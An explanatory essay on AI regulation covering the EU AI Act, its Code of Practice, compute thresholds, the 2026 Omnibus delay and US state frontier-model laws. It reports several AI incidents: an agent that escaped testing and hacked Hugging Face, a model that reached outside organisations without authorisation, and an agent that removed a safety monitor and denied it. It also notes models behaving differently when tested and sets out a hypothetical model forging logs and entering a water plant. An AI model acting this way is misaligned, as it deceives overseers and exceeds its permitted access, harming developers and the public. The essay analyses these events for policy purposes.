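# Regulating fast-changing AGI technology and the case for international rules

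## Why law struggles to keep up with general-purpose AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several large companies are trying to build it, and people in almost every country already use their current models. Governments have responded with statutes, voluntary codes and international declarations, but there is still no agreed legal or scientific definition of AGI. In *Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI*, Hatta (2025) notes this lack of consensus and defines AGI as a system capable of recursive self-improvement or self-replication. The definition comes from the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that came out of a 2017 conference of AI researchers. It doesn't require broad ability, so it would include a program that could copy itself across the internet but knew nothing of law or medicine, and exclude a model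 that outperformed most lawyers and doctors but could not alter or copy itself.

If a legislature wrote "AGI" into a statute, companies and inspectors would argue over whether the statute applied to anything at all. Hatta reports that some scholars also think it premature to regulate a technology that does not exist and may never exist. Lawmakers have mostly chosen an existing category instead, the general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and which developers can build into many products. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term in much the same way in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Some laws single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

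A model is also different from the product built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A legal duty on the model's maker does not automatically cover the company that sells the product.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law governing it. Larry Downes gave an early account of it in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*, where he argued that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

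Governments cannot close the gap simply by acting sooner, for a reason David Collingridge of the University of Aston in England gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change its course easily, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time wide use has made the harms visible, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge proposed introducing technologies in small steps and keeping them flexible, so that mistakes would do little damage and people could learn from them.

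At least 700 million people a week were using the leading general-purpose AI systems by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, who add that fixing a problem after release disrupts the operations that rely on the model. They call the policymaker's position an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm. But acting early is also risky, because an ineffective law can become entrenched just as a technology can. Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, has called the Collingridge dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem with a built-in answer, which is to control a technology while it is still young. That answer, the one usually drawn from Collingridge, is less obvious if early laws are hard to undo.

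The research group Epoch AI measures how fast AI is improving with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into a single scale. Using data from 1 September 2026, it drew a straight line through the models that had set a record on release. The line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The equivalent line for models not trained to reason this way rises by 6 points a year. Thirteen reasoning models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every seven or eight weeks.

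At 14 points a year, the top score would rise by about 28 points while a legislature spent two years on a bill. For comparison, GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, are 24 points apart. These figures give a sense of scale, but the index measures only performance on tests, not the harms a higher score brings or its effect on the law. Bengio and colleagues also warn that test results often overstate how useful a model is in practice. Some laws still apply as scores rise, such as a ban on fraud, which covers fraud committed with a model of any ability. The pacing problem most affects laws whose wording depends on the state of the technology, for instance those that name a particular test or amount of computation.

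### What compliance requires

Compliance means meeting a legal duty and being able to show this to whoever checks. It requires a duty, a way to measure whether someone has met it, a person or body able to check, and a sanction for failure. A speed limit has all four: the number on the sign, the radar gun, the police officer and the fine. Cars also change slowly enough that a limit set twenty years ago still makes sense.

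A law regulating general-purpose AI must first specify whom it binds, which is already difficult. One method is a compute threshold, which applies the law to developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Developers can estimate this amount before training begins, and more training computation still produces better models. But Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation when the model is used. A threshold that counts only training computation leaves out the computation used to answer users' questions.

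Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", further weakens the link between computation and ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used outputs from its R1 model to fine-tune another model, V3, for about $10,000, not counting V3's initial training. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Small models have also caught up with older large ones. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4, the frontier model of March 2023, scored 126, while gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose trained parameters OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to run or alter, scored 137.

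Even when a legal duty binds the right company, the product it covers keeps changing. Suppose a regulator tests a model in January and approves it. Over the following months the developer may fine-tune it again, connect it to databases of recent facts, or add "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan ahead and act on a computer. The developer may also let the model compute for longer before each answer, a technique that has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. By December the model may have abilities that nobody tested before it was approved. Bengio and colleagues describe updates after release as an ordinary stage of development, which lets developers keep adding abilities without repeating the full initial training.

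Tests of AI models go out of date. Once many models score near the top of a benchmark, it is "saturated" and no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. Models have also become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it than in ordinary use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, adapts better to each new model, but its results vary with the testers, the number of rounds and the tools the model can reach. Researchers have also questioned whether other teams can reproduce those results. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer can evidently carry out every test that a statute requires and still not know whether its model is dangerous.

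Regulators need access and expertise to check AI models, and governments have very unequal amounts of both. Developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and developers in China another 24.2%, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite. Most other governments therefore regulate models whose developers, records and engineers are abroad. Within a country, a single model may serve hospitals, banks and schools, so a regulator responsible for one sector sees only part of its use. Outside red teams often have limited access to the model, and developers, deployers and infrastructure providers share only fragments of information.

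To impose a sanction, a regulator must identify who is responsible and have the power to penalize them. This is difficult when a company in one country develops a model, a company in another builds it into a customer-service chatbot, and a customer in a third is harmed. Responsibility is even harder to assign when an AI agent acts on its own. Delays also weaken sanctions. At the recent pace, developers would release about seven record-setting models during a year-long investigation. The regulator could still impose a fine, but an order to correct the original model would achieve little if the developer had already replaced it.

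### Legal and moral standards

A company can comply with every applicable law and still act wrongly, or break a law for good reasons, for example by refusing to help a government censor its critics. This gap between law and morality matters every day with general-purpose models, because users ask about almost everything and laws don't cover most of it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) uses the example of a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Selling tobacco is legal in most countries, but many people think it is wrong. The compliant answer supplies the plan, while an answer that begins by raising the ethics of the business counts as a violation. This puts the user's freedom to choose above moral objections to the business, which is itself a moral position. Another company could reasonably take the opposite one. OpenAI writes that models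 often work in areas with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree".

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand human intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values on which the new version is based: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A "chain of command" ranks the instructions a model receives. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

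The law is one of several limits in this scheme. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that the top-level rules, which neither developers nor users can override, now put more emphasis on preventing breaches of applicable laws and the exposure of private information, and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this change is bad. Much of the rest of the spec covers matters that few statutes address. For example, when a user seems about to make a mistake, the model should raise the consequences and then leave the decision to the user.

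Laws differ from country to country, and sometimes they conflict with what a developer believes to be right. In an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised to be open about significant changes it makes to a model's behaviour because of local laws, especially changes that could affect fundamental human rights. It also said that localisation should never override its more important principles, except for legal compliance, so local law can prevail when the two conflict.

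Other developers have written different codes. Microsoft published its own in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles of action. Bengio and colleagues expect the level of risk that people will accept to vary between regions, which makes a single moral code for all models much harder to agree on than a rule such as a common deadline for reporting accidents.

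### Rules, standards and soft law

Lawyers distinguish fixed rules from open-ended standards. A fixed rule settles in advance what people must do: drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour. An open-ended standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a court or regulator to judge the conduct afterwards. Rules are easier to follow and to check, and they go out of date sooner. Standards last longer, but a company cannot be sure beforehand that it complies, and regulators in two countries may read the same words differently. (Technical standards, such as an agreed testing method, are a separate matter and tend to resemble detailed rules.)

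OpenAI's Model Spec once instructed models to show their work before answering difficult calculations. Later models learned to do this in training, so the instruction became unnecessary. In October, OpenAI removed most of the document's detailed style guidance but kept firm boundaries. It had argued in March against reducing the whole document to "be helpful and safe", because people could not then debate which requests a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions itself. The same objection applies to a statute that only requires AI to be "safe".

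OpenAI can make such revisions quickly. Anyone at the company can propose a change, staff from several departments approve the result, and the company aims to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead of what its models already do. Legislatures move more slowly, and the European Union had to amend its AI Act before it fully applied.

Soft law, meaning codes, principles and pledges that no court enforces directly, is attractive mainly for its speed. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that bind the parties they cover. Either can contain rules or standards. For example, a company may pledge to publish its test results within 30 days (a rule) or to develop AI responsibly (a standard). In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that state which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues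 found that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define dangerous levels of ability and what happens when a model reaches one. Governments and international bodies have also produced soft law, including China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and a reporting framework from the G7 group of large economies.

Soft law usually lacks an independent checker and sanctions. The Model Spec contains written commitments, and since March 2026 OpenAI has published test scenarios for measuring how well its models follow them. But OpenAI trains the models, writes the tests and decides what to do about the results. It says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the October update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI can also lower a standard without asking anyone. The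 principle that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions used to be at the top level, where users cannot override it. In October OpenAI moved it to a level where they can. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may change little in practice given what users could already instruct a model to do.

Voluntary measures may still reduce risk, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether they do, partly because companies report few incidents. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these measures into legal requirements.

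## The European Union's AI Act, amended before it fully applied

The European Union chose to regulate almost every use of AI in a single statute. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, reached a deal on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties apply in stages, the first from February 2025 and the last large group from August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

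### A law organised by purpose

The proposal treated AI much as EU law treats lifts or medical devices, with the manufacturer checking a product against a list of requirements before selling it. How much a company must do depends on what its system is for.

The Act bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. It permits "high-risk" systems under detailed conditions. Some of these do sensitive jobs on their own, such as screening job applicants, assessing credit or marking exams. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates. The provider of either kind, the Act's word for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must manage risks, check its data, keep logs and documentation, and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an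 "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Lighter disclosure rules require chatbot providers to make clear that users are talking to a machine, and providers of image generators to mark the output as artificial. The Act places almost no duties on most other software, such as spam filters.

General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because the same model can do many things, from writing poems to ranking job applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal. Six days later the Council adopted its negotiating position, which mentioned general-purpose AI but left the Commission to settle the detailed requirements later. Parliament went further in June 2023 and placed duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted and proposed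 self-regulation through codes of conduct. The compromise was a separate chapter with modest duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for the most capable.

Legislators agreed on this chapter about a year after ChatGPT appeared, which is quick for the EU. The strongest public models at the time were of GPT-4's generation. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. The Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

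### Duties on general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply wherever the provider is based, and providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Providers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

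The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The examples in its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* include nuclear or chemical incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, threats to their fundamental rights, and models that escape human control. Because the definition refers to whichever models are most advanced at the time, it does not go out of date as a list of named models would. However, developers have little idea in advance whether their next model will qualify.

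Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them from intruders. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the criteria or will meet them.

The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. A company can be punished just for refusing a request for information. The maximum fine for using a banned practice is 7% of turnover or €35 million. Fines go to public budgets, and separate liability laws cover compensation for victims.

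### The Code of Practice

The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk is too general for engineers to act on without more detail, so the Act provides for a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. They finished two months after the statutory deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter commits signatories, among other things, to respect machine-readable instructions that tell web crawlers to stay away. Both apply to general-purpose models of any size. The safety and security chapter, by far the longest, covers only models with systemic risk and takes a provider through a sequence of steps:

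1. Write a safety framework that sets out, before the results are in, which level of risk the company will accept.
2. Identify the model's risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.
3. Estimate each risk with tests of the model and scenarios of how harm could come about.
4. Compare the estimates with the limits in the framework, and add safeguards or hold the model back if the risk is too high.
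5. Send the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, a report on the assessment before release.
6. Keep watching after release and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

The deadlines in the last step are rules in the legal sense, and an official could check compliance from the dates alone. The fourth step is much looser because each company sets its own limits. Two developers could find the same danger in their models, make opposite decisions about release, and both follow the Code.

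The Code is still soft law, though it has a statutory basis. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, describes such codes in its preamble as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they give no presumption of conformity. A company that follows a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the EU has officially recognised) gets that presumption, so regulators assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. Following the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it does not shift the burden of proof in the same way.

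Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Microsoft and IBM also signed. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and no Chinese developer appeared on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the Act. They must achieve the same results by other means and explain how, and they can expect more questions. The Commission must also consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, which gives companies a financial reason to sign.

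### The compute threshold, worked through

The Act imposes heavier duties on some models, and Article 51 presumes that a model is among them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. When the Commission explained this threshold in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were building them.

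A developer can estimate the figure with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold but well below California's, which is 10²⁶. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds however capable the model is. The second model would still be subject to the basic duties, because the Commission's guidelines treat models above about 10²³ FLOP that can generate text or images as general-purpose.

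The formula also shows how easily a developer can stay under the threshold. The first company could stay below 10²⁵ FLOP by stopping training after 8.3 trillion tokens, while the second wouldn't reach it until about 56 trillion. Some large models stay under the threshold because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, and V3 was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out in December 2024.

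LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) summarises the main objections to the threshold, which are that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning all let developers get more ability from less computation. The Act's preamble partly addresses these objections by counting computation for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, as well as the initial training run, but it does not account for algorithms that need less computation to learn. The case for the threshold is mostly practical, because a company can calculate the total computation months before anyone could test the finished model, and without revealing what the model contains.

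The threshold is only a presumption, and it can be wrong in both directions. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes how a provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model does not create a systemic risk. The provider must base that argument on the model's capabilities.

Under Article 51(1), the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model's abilities or impact match those of models above it. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, according to the Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel*. Annex XIII lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computation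 used, benchmark results, the number of users, and the model's reach among businesses, with 10,000 registered business users in the EU counting as high impact.

This should catch a model like the second one in the example if it turns out to be dangerous, but more slowly. A company whose model is above the 10²⁵ threshold has to report it, usually before release. Below the threshold, officials or panel members must first notice the model, then gather evidence about it and make a decision that the company can contest. People may have used the model for months by then, and if its weights are public, the company cannot take them back.

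The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is much faster than amending a statute. But the Act requires the Commission to consider both algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency. Better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computing lets more companies cross it with ordinary models, which is a reason to raise it.

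### The first four months of enforcement

Until August 2026, the AI Office could only request cooperation through what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and companies decided how much to show. The Next Web describes a months-long wait for access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack abilities. Since 2 August, as the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though dialogue remains its "first tool of choice".

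The Commission received these powers just after two incidents had shown why it might need them. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. By 31 July, the Commission was in talks with both companies, as Reuters' Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

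The Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, considers misleading in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler found the Office very cooperative before August. It now assumes that companies have spent the preceding year checking whether their models qualify, writing the documentation, and either signing the Code or finding another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security and copyright, but she did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

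On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. Regnier also said that the Act "is fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because Parliament and the Council had postponed its largest part a few weeks earlier.

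In October it became clearer that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts this from a Euronews article, which called the cases the first test of the Act's limits. The limit in question is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers argue that a hack committed during a test therefore falls outside the Act.

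Article 55 of the Act is a good reply to the lawyers, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. If the lawyers are right, the word "development" has little effect. The Commission's position looks strongest where a company was running further tests on a model it already sold in Europe, and weakest where the company had never released the model. Unreleased models are also the greater safety concern, since an agent can break out of a laboratory months before anyone decides to sell it. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, so the company evidently did not want to rely on the exemption.

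By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The only measures known by early December were requests for information, with no reported fine, restriction or recall, though four months is a short time for a legal investigation.

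Staffing is part of the explanation. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources" but does not specify an amount. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare, including how much computation they used. The EU has little capacity to check that figure, so a developer that understated it might avoid those duties without anyone noticing.

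### What the AI Omnibus changed

In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Regnier ruled one out, but in November the Commission proposed a delay anyway, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an agreement expected in late April 2026 was delayed by disagreement over how to treat products that existing safety laws cover. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

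| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
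| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Stand-alone systems such as hiring software will therefore come under the high-risk duties more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, and five years after ChatGPT's release. Legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models late in the process, but it has taken effect before these duties.

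The main reason is the difference between a code and a harmonised standard. The high-risk duties use many open-ended terms. A hiring tool needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify which errors to count, or how many a company may tolerate for different groups of applicants. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. In May 2023 the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write them by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their committees work by consensus and had to start from scratch on many subjects, whereas a small group of appointed experts could settle the wording of the Code. A company can comply without a standard, but it must then interpret the law itself, risk a regulator disagreeing and, for some biometric systems, bring in an outside assessor.

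Governments were also late in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council cite this, along with the missing standards and guidance, as a reason for the delay, and say that keeping the original date would have raised costs more than they could justify. The best defence of the postponement is that the high-risk chapter had duties and penalties, but in many cases companies had no agreed way to measure compliance and no authority ready to check it. Enforcing it in August would have rewarded companies that could afford to make good guesses about what compliance required, and different countries would probably have reached different answers.

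Supporters can add that the Omnibus tightens some rules. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also strengthens the AI Office, which now supervises most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This closes some of the gap between regulating a model like GPT-5 and regulating a system like ChatGPT. In those cases the Office can enter business premises in the EU, question staff, copy records and impose daily penalties for obstruction, although much of the evidence is in California.

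Critics of the delay are concerned first about the people the high-risk duties are meant to protect, such as the job applicants and borrowers whom employers and banks already sort with AI. These people keep their rights under discrimination and data-protection law, but they will wait another sixteen months for the documentation and oversight that could help them discover an error. The delay also favours companies that did nothing, counting on a postponement, over competitors that spent money to prepare for August 2026. That will make the next deadline less believable.

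The Act's treatment of existing systems creates a less obvious problem. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. The Omnibus clarifies that a company that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Moving the date to December 2027 therefore means that every system launched in the additional sixteen months can stay outside the duties indefinitely. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by August 2030. The late standards do not explain this exemption, since legislators could have moved the date and still required existing systems to comply after a few years.

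The Commission had wanted the duties to start six months after it confirmed that enough support, such as standards, was available, or twelve months after for AI in products, with the dates in the table as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council chose the fixed dates alone. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and a late standard can no longer postpone the law by itself. But if the standards are still missing in autumn 2027, the EU will have to choose between enforcing duties that companies cannot reliably measure and passing another amendment. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing, but these were late as well.

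Legislators tried to allow for technologies that the standards do not yet cover. The Omnibus contains a new list of the types of AI that outside assessors can apply to examine, including an entry for emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The Commission can extend this list without a new statute. It has also published a draft template for the fundamental-rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

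## State and federal rules in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. Three states have written their own rules for frontier models, the White House has tried to stop states from doing so, and members of Congress disagree about whether a federal law should replace the state ones. These disputes also affect the many countries that use American models.

### Three state laws

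California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then signed a less strict successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 was the first frontier safety law in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating an amendment with legislators. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with wording close to California's. Illinois followed on 6 July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill that had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, as MeriTalk reported.

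The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the RAISE amendment from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match almost word for word. A frontier model is one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping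 control.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers testing, safeguards, incident response and the protection of unreleased model weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments and their results. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The laws therefore cover some unreleased models, while the European Commission's powers over such models are in dispute.

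Company frameworks used to be voluntary, but a company that violates its own is now breaking the law and can be penalized. Each company still sets its own limits, as under the EU's Code of Practice, and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
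| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
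| First state report on incidents due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

New York also requires large developers to register. They must file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The Illinois audit is the biggest difference between the three. The auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and can require the auditor to read documents on its premises without copying them. The audit covers compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework, so an auditor could find full compliance even if that framework is weak.

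California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that California's maximum was cut from $10 million, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives New York's original maximums as $10 million and $30 million. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. In both states these penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and would have to report incidents, but it would not face these fines if it failed to report them.

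The two states also handle technological change differently. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's office can add reporting and publication duties by regulation, which is usually faster than passing a law.

### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose a large developer based in San Francisco has offices in New York and Chicago. Staff in all three cities use an unreleased model to write software, and nobody is testing it for deception. On the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the model's logs. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the security team has good evidence that the model forged the logs to hide its work on hacking tools.

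All three laws treat a model's deception of its developer to get around controls as a "critical safety incident" if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The discussion here assumes that the deception does materially increase that risk.

Illinois gives the company 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so its report is due by 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 March. New York's 72 hours run from either that point or the company's own determination that an incident has occurred. If managers made that determination on Friday afternoon, the company might argue that it had until Monday afternoon, though a cautious lawyer would file on Saturday. California allows 15 days from discovery, which means Thursday 18 March if the company discovered the incident on Wednesday. Officials in California, the company's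 home state, could hear about it twelve days after officials in Illinois and New York.

Now suppose that at noon on Thursday 4 March, the team finds that the model has entered the control system of a water-treatment plant and could poison the supply. All three laws require the company to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, which means by noon on Friday. The texts are less clear about whether this alert replaces the ordinary report to the state office.

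A different incident might trigger no deadline at all. The other categories of reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury caused by theft of model weights or loss of control. California's legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to events that cause actual harm. If an agent escaped a test and broke into another company's computers, but injured nobody and caused limited damage, the incident would probably count only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way described above. OpenAI notified the EU after its agent hacked Hugging Face in July, but under these definitions it may have had no duty to tell California.

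The state laws offer a way to reduce duplicate reporting. A state can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a company can then comply with the federal rule instead. New York would still receive a copy of the report.

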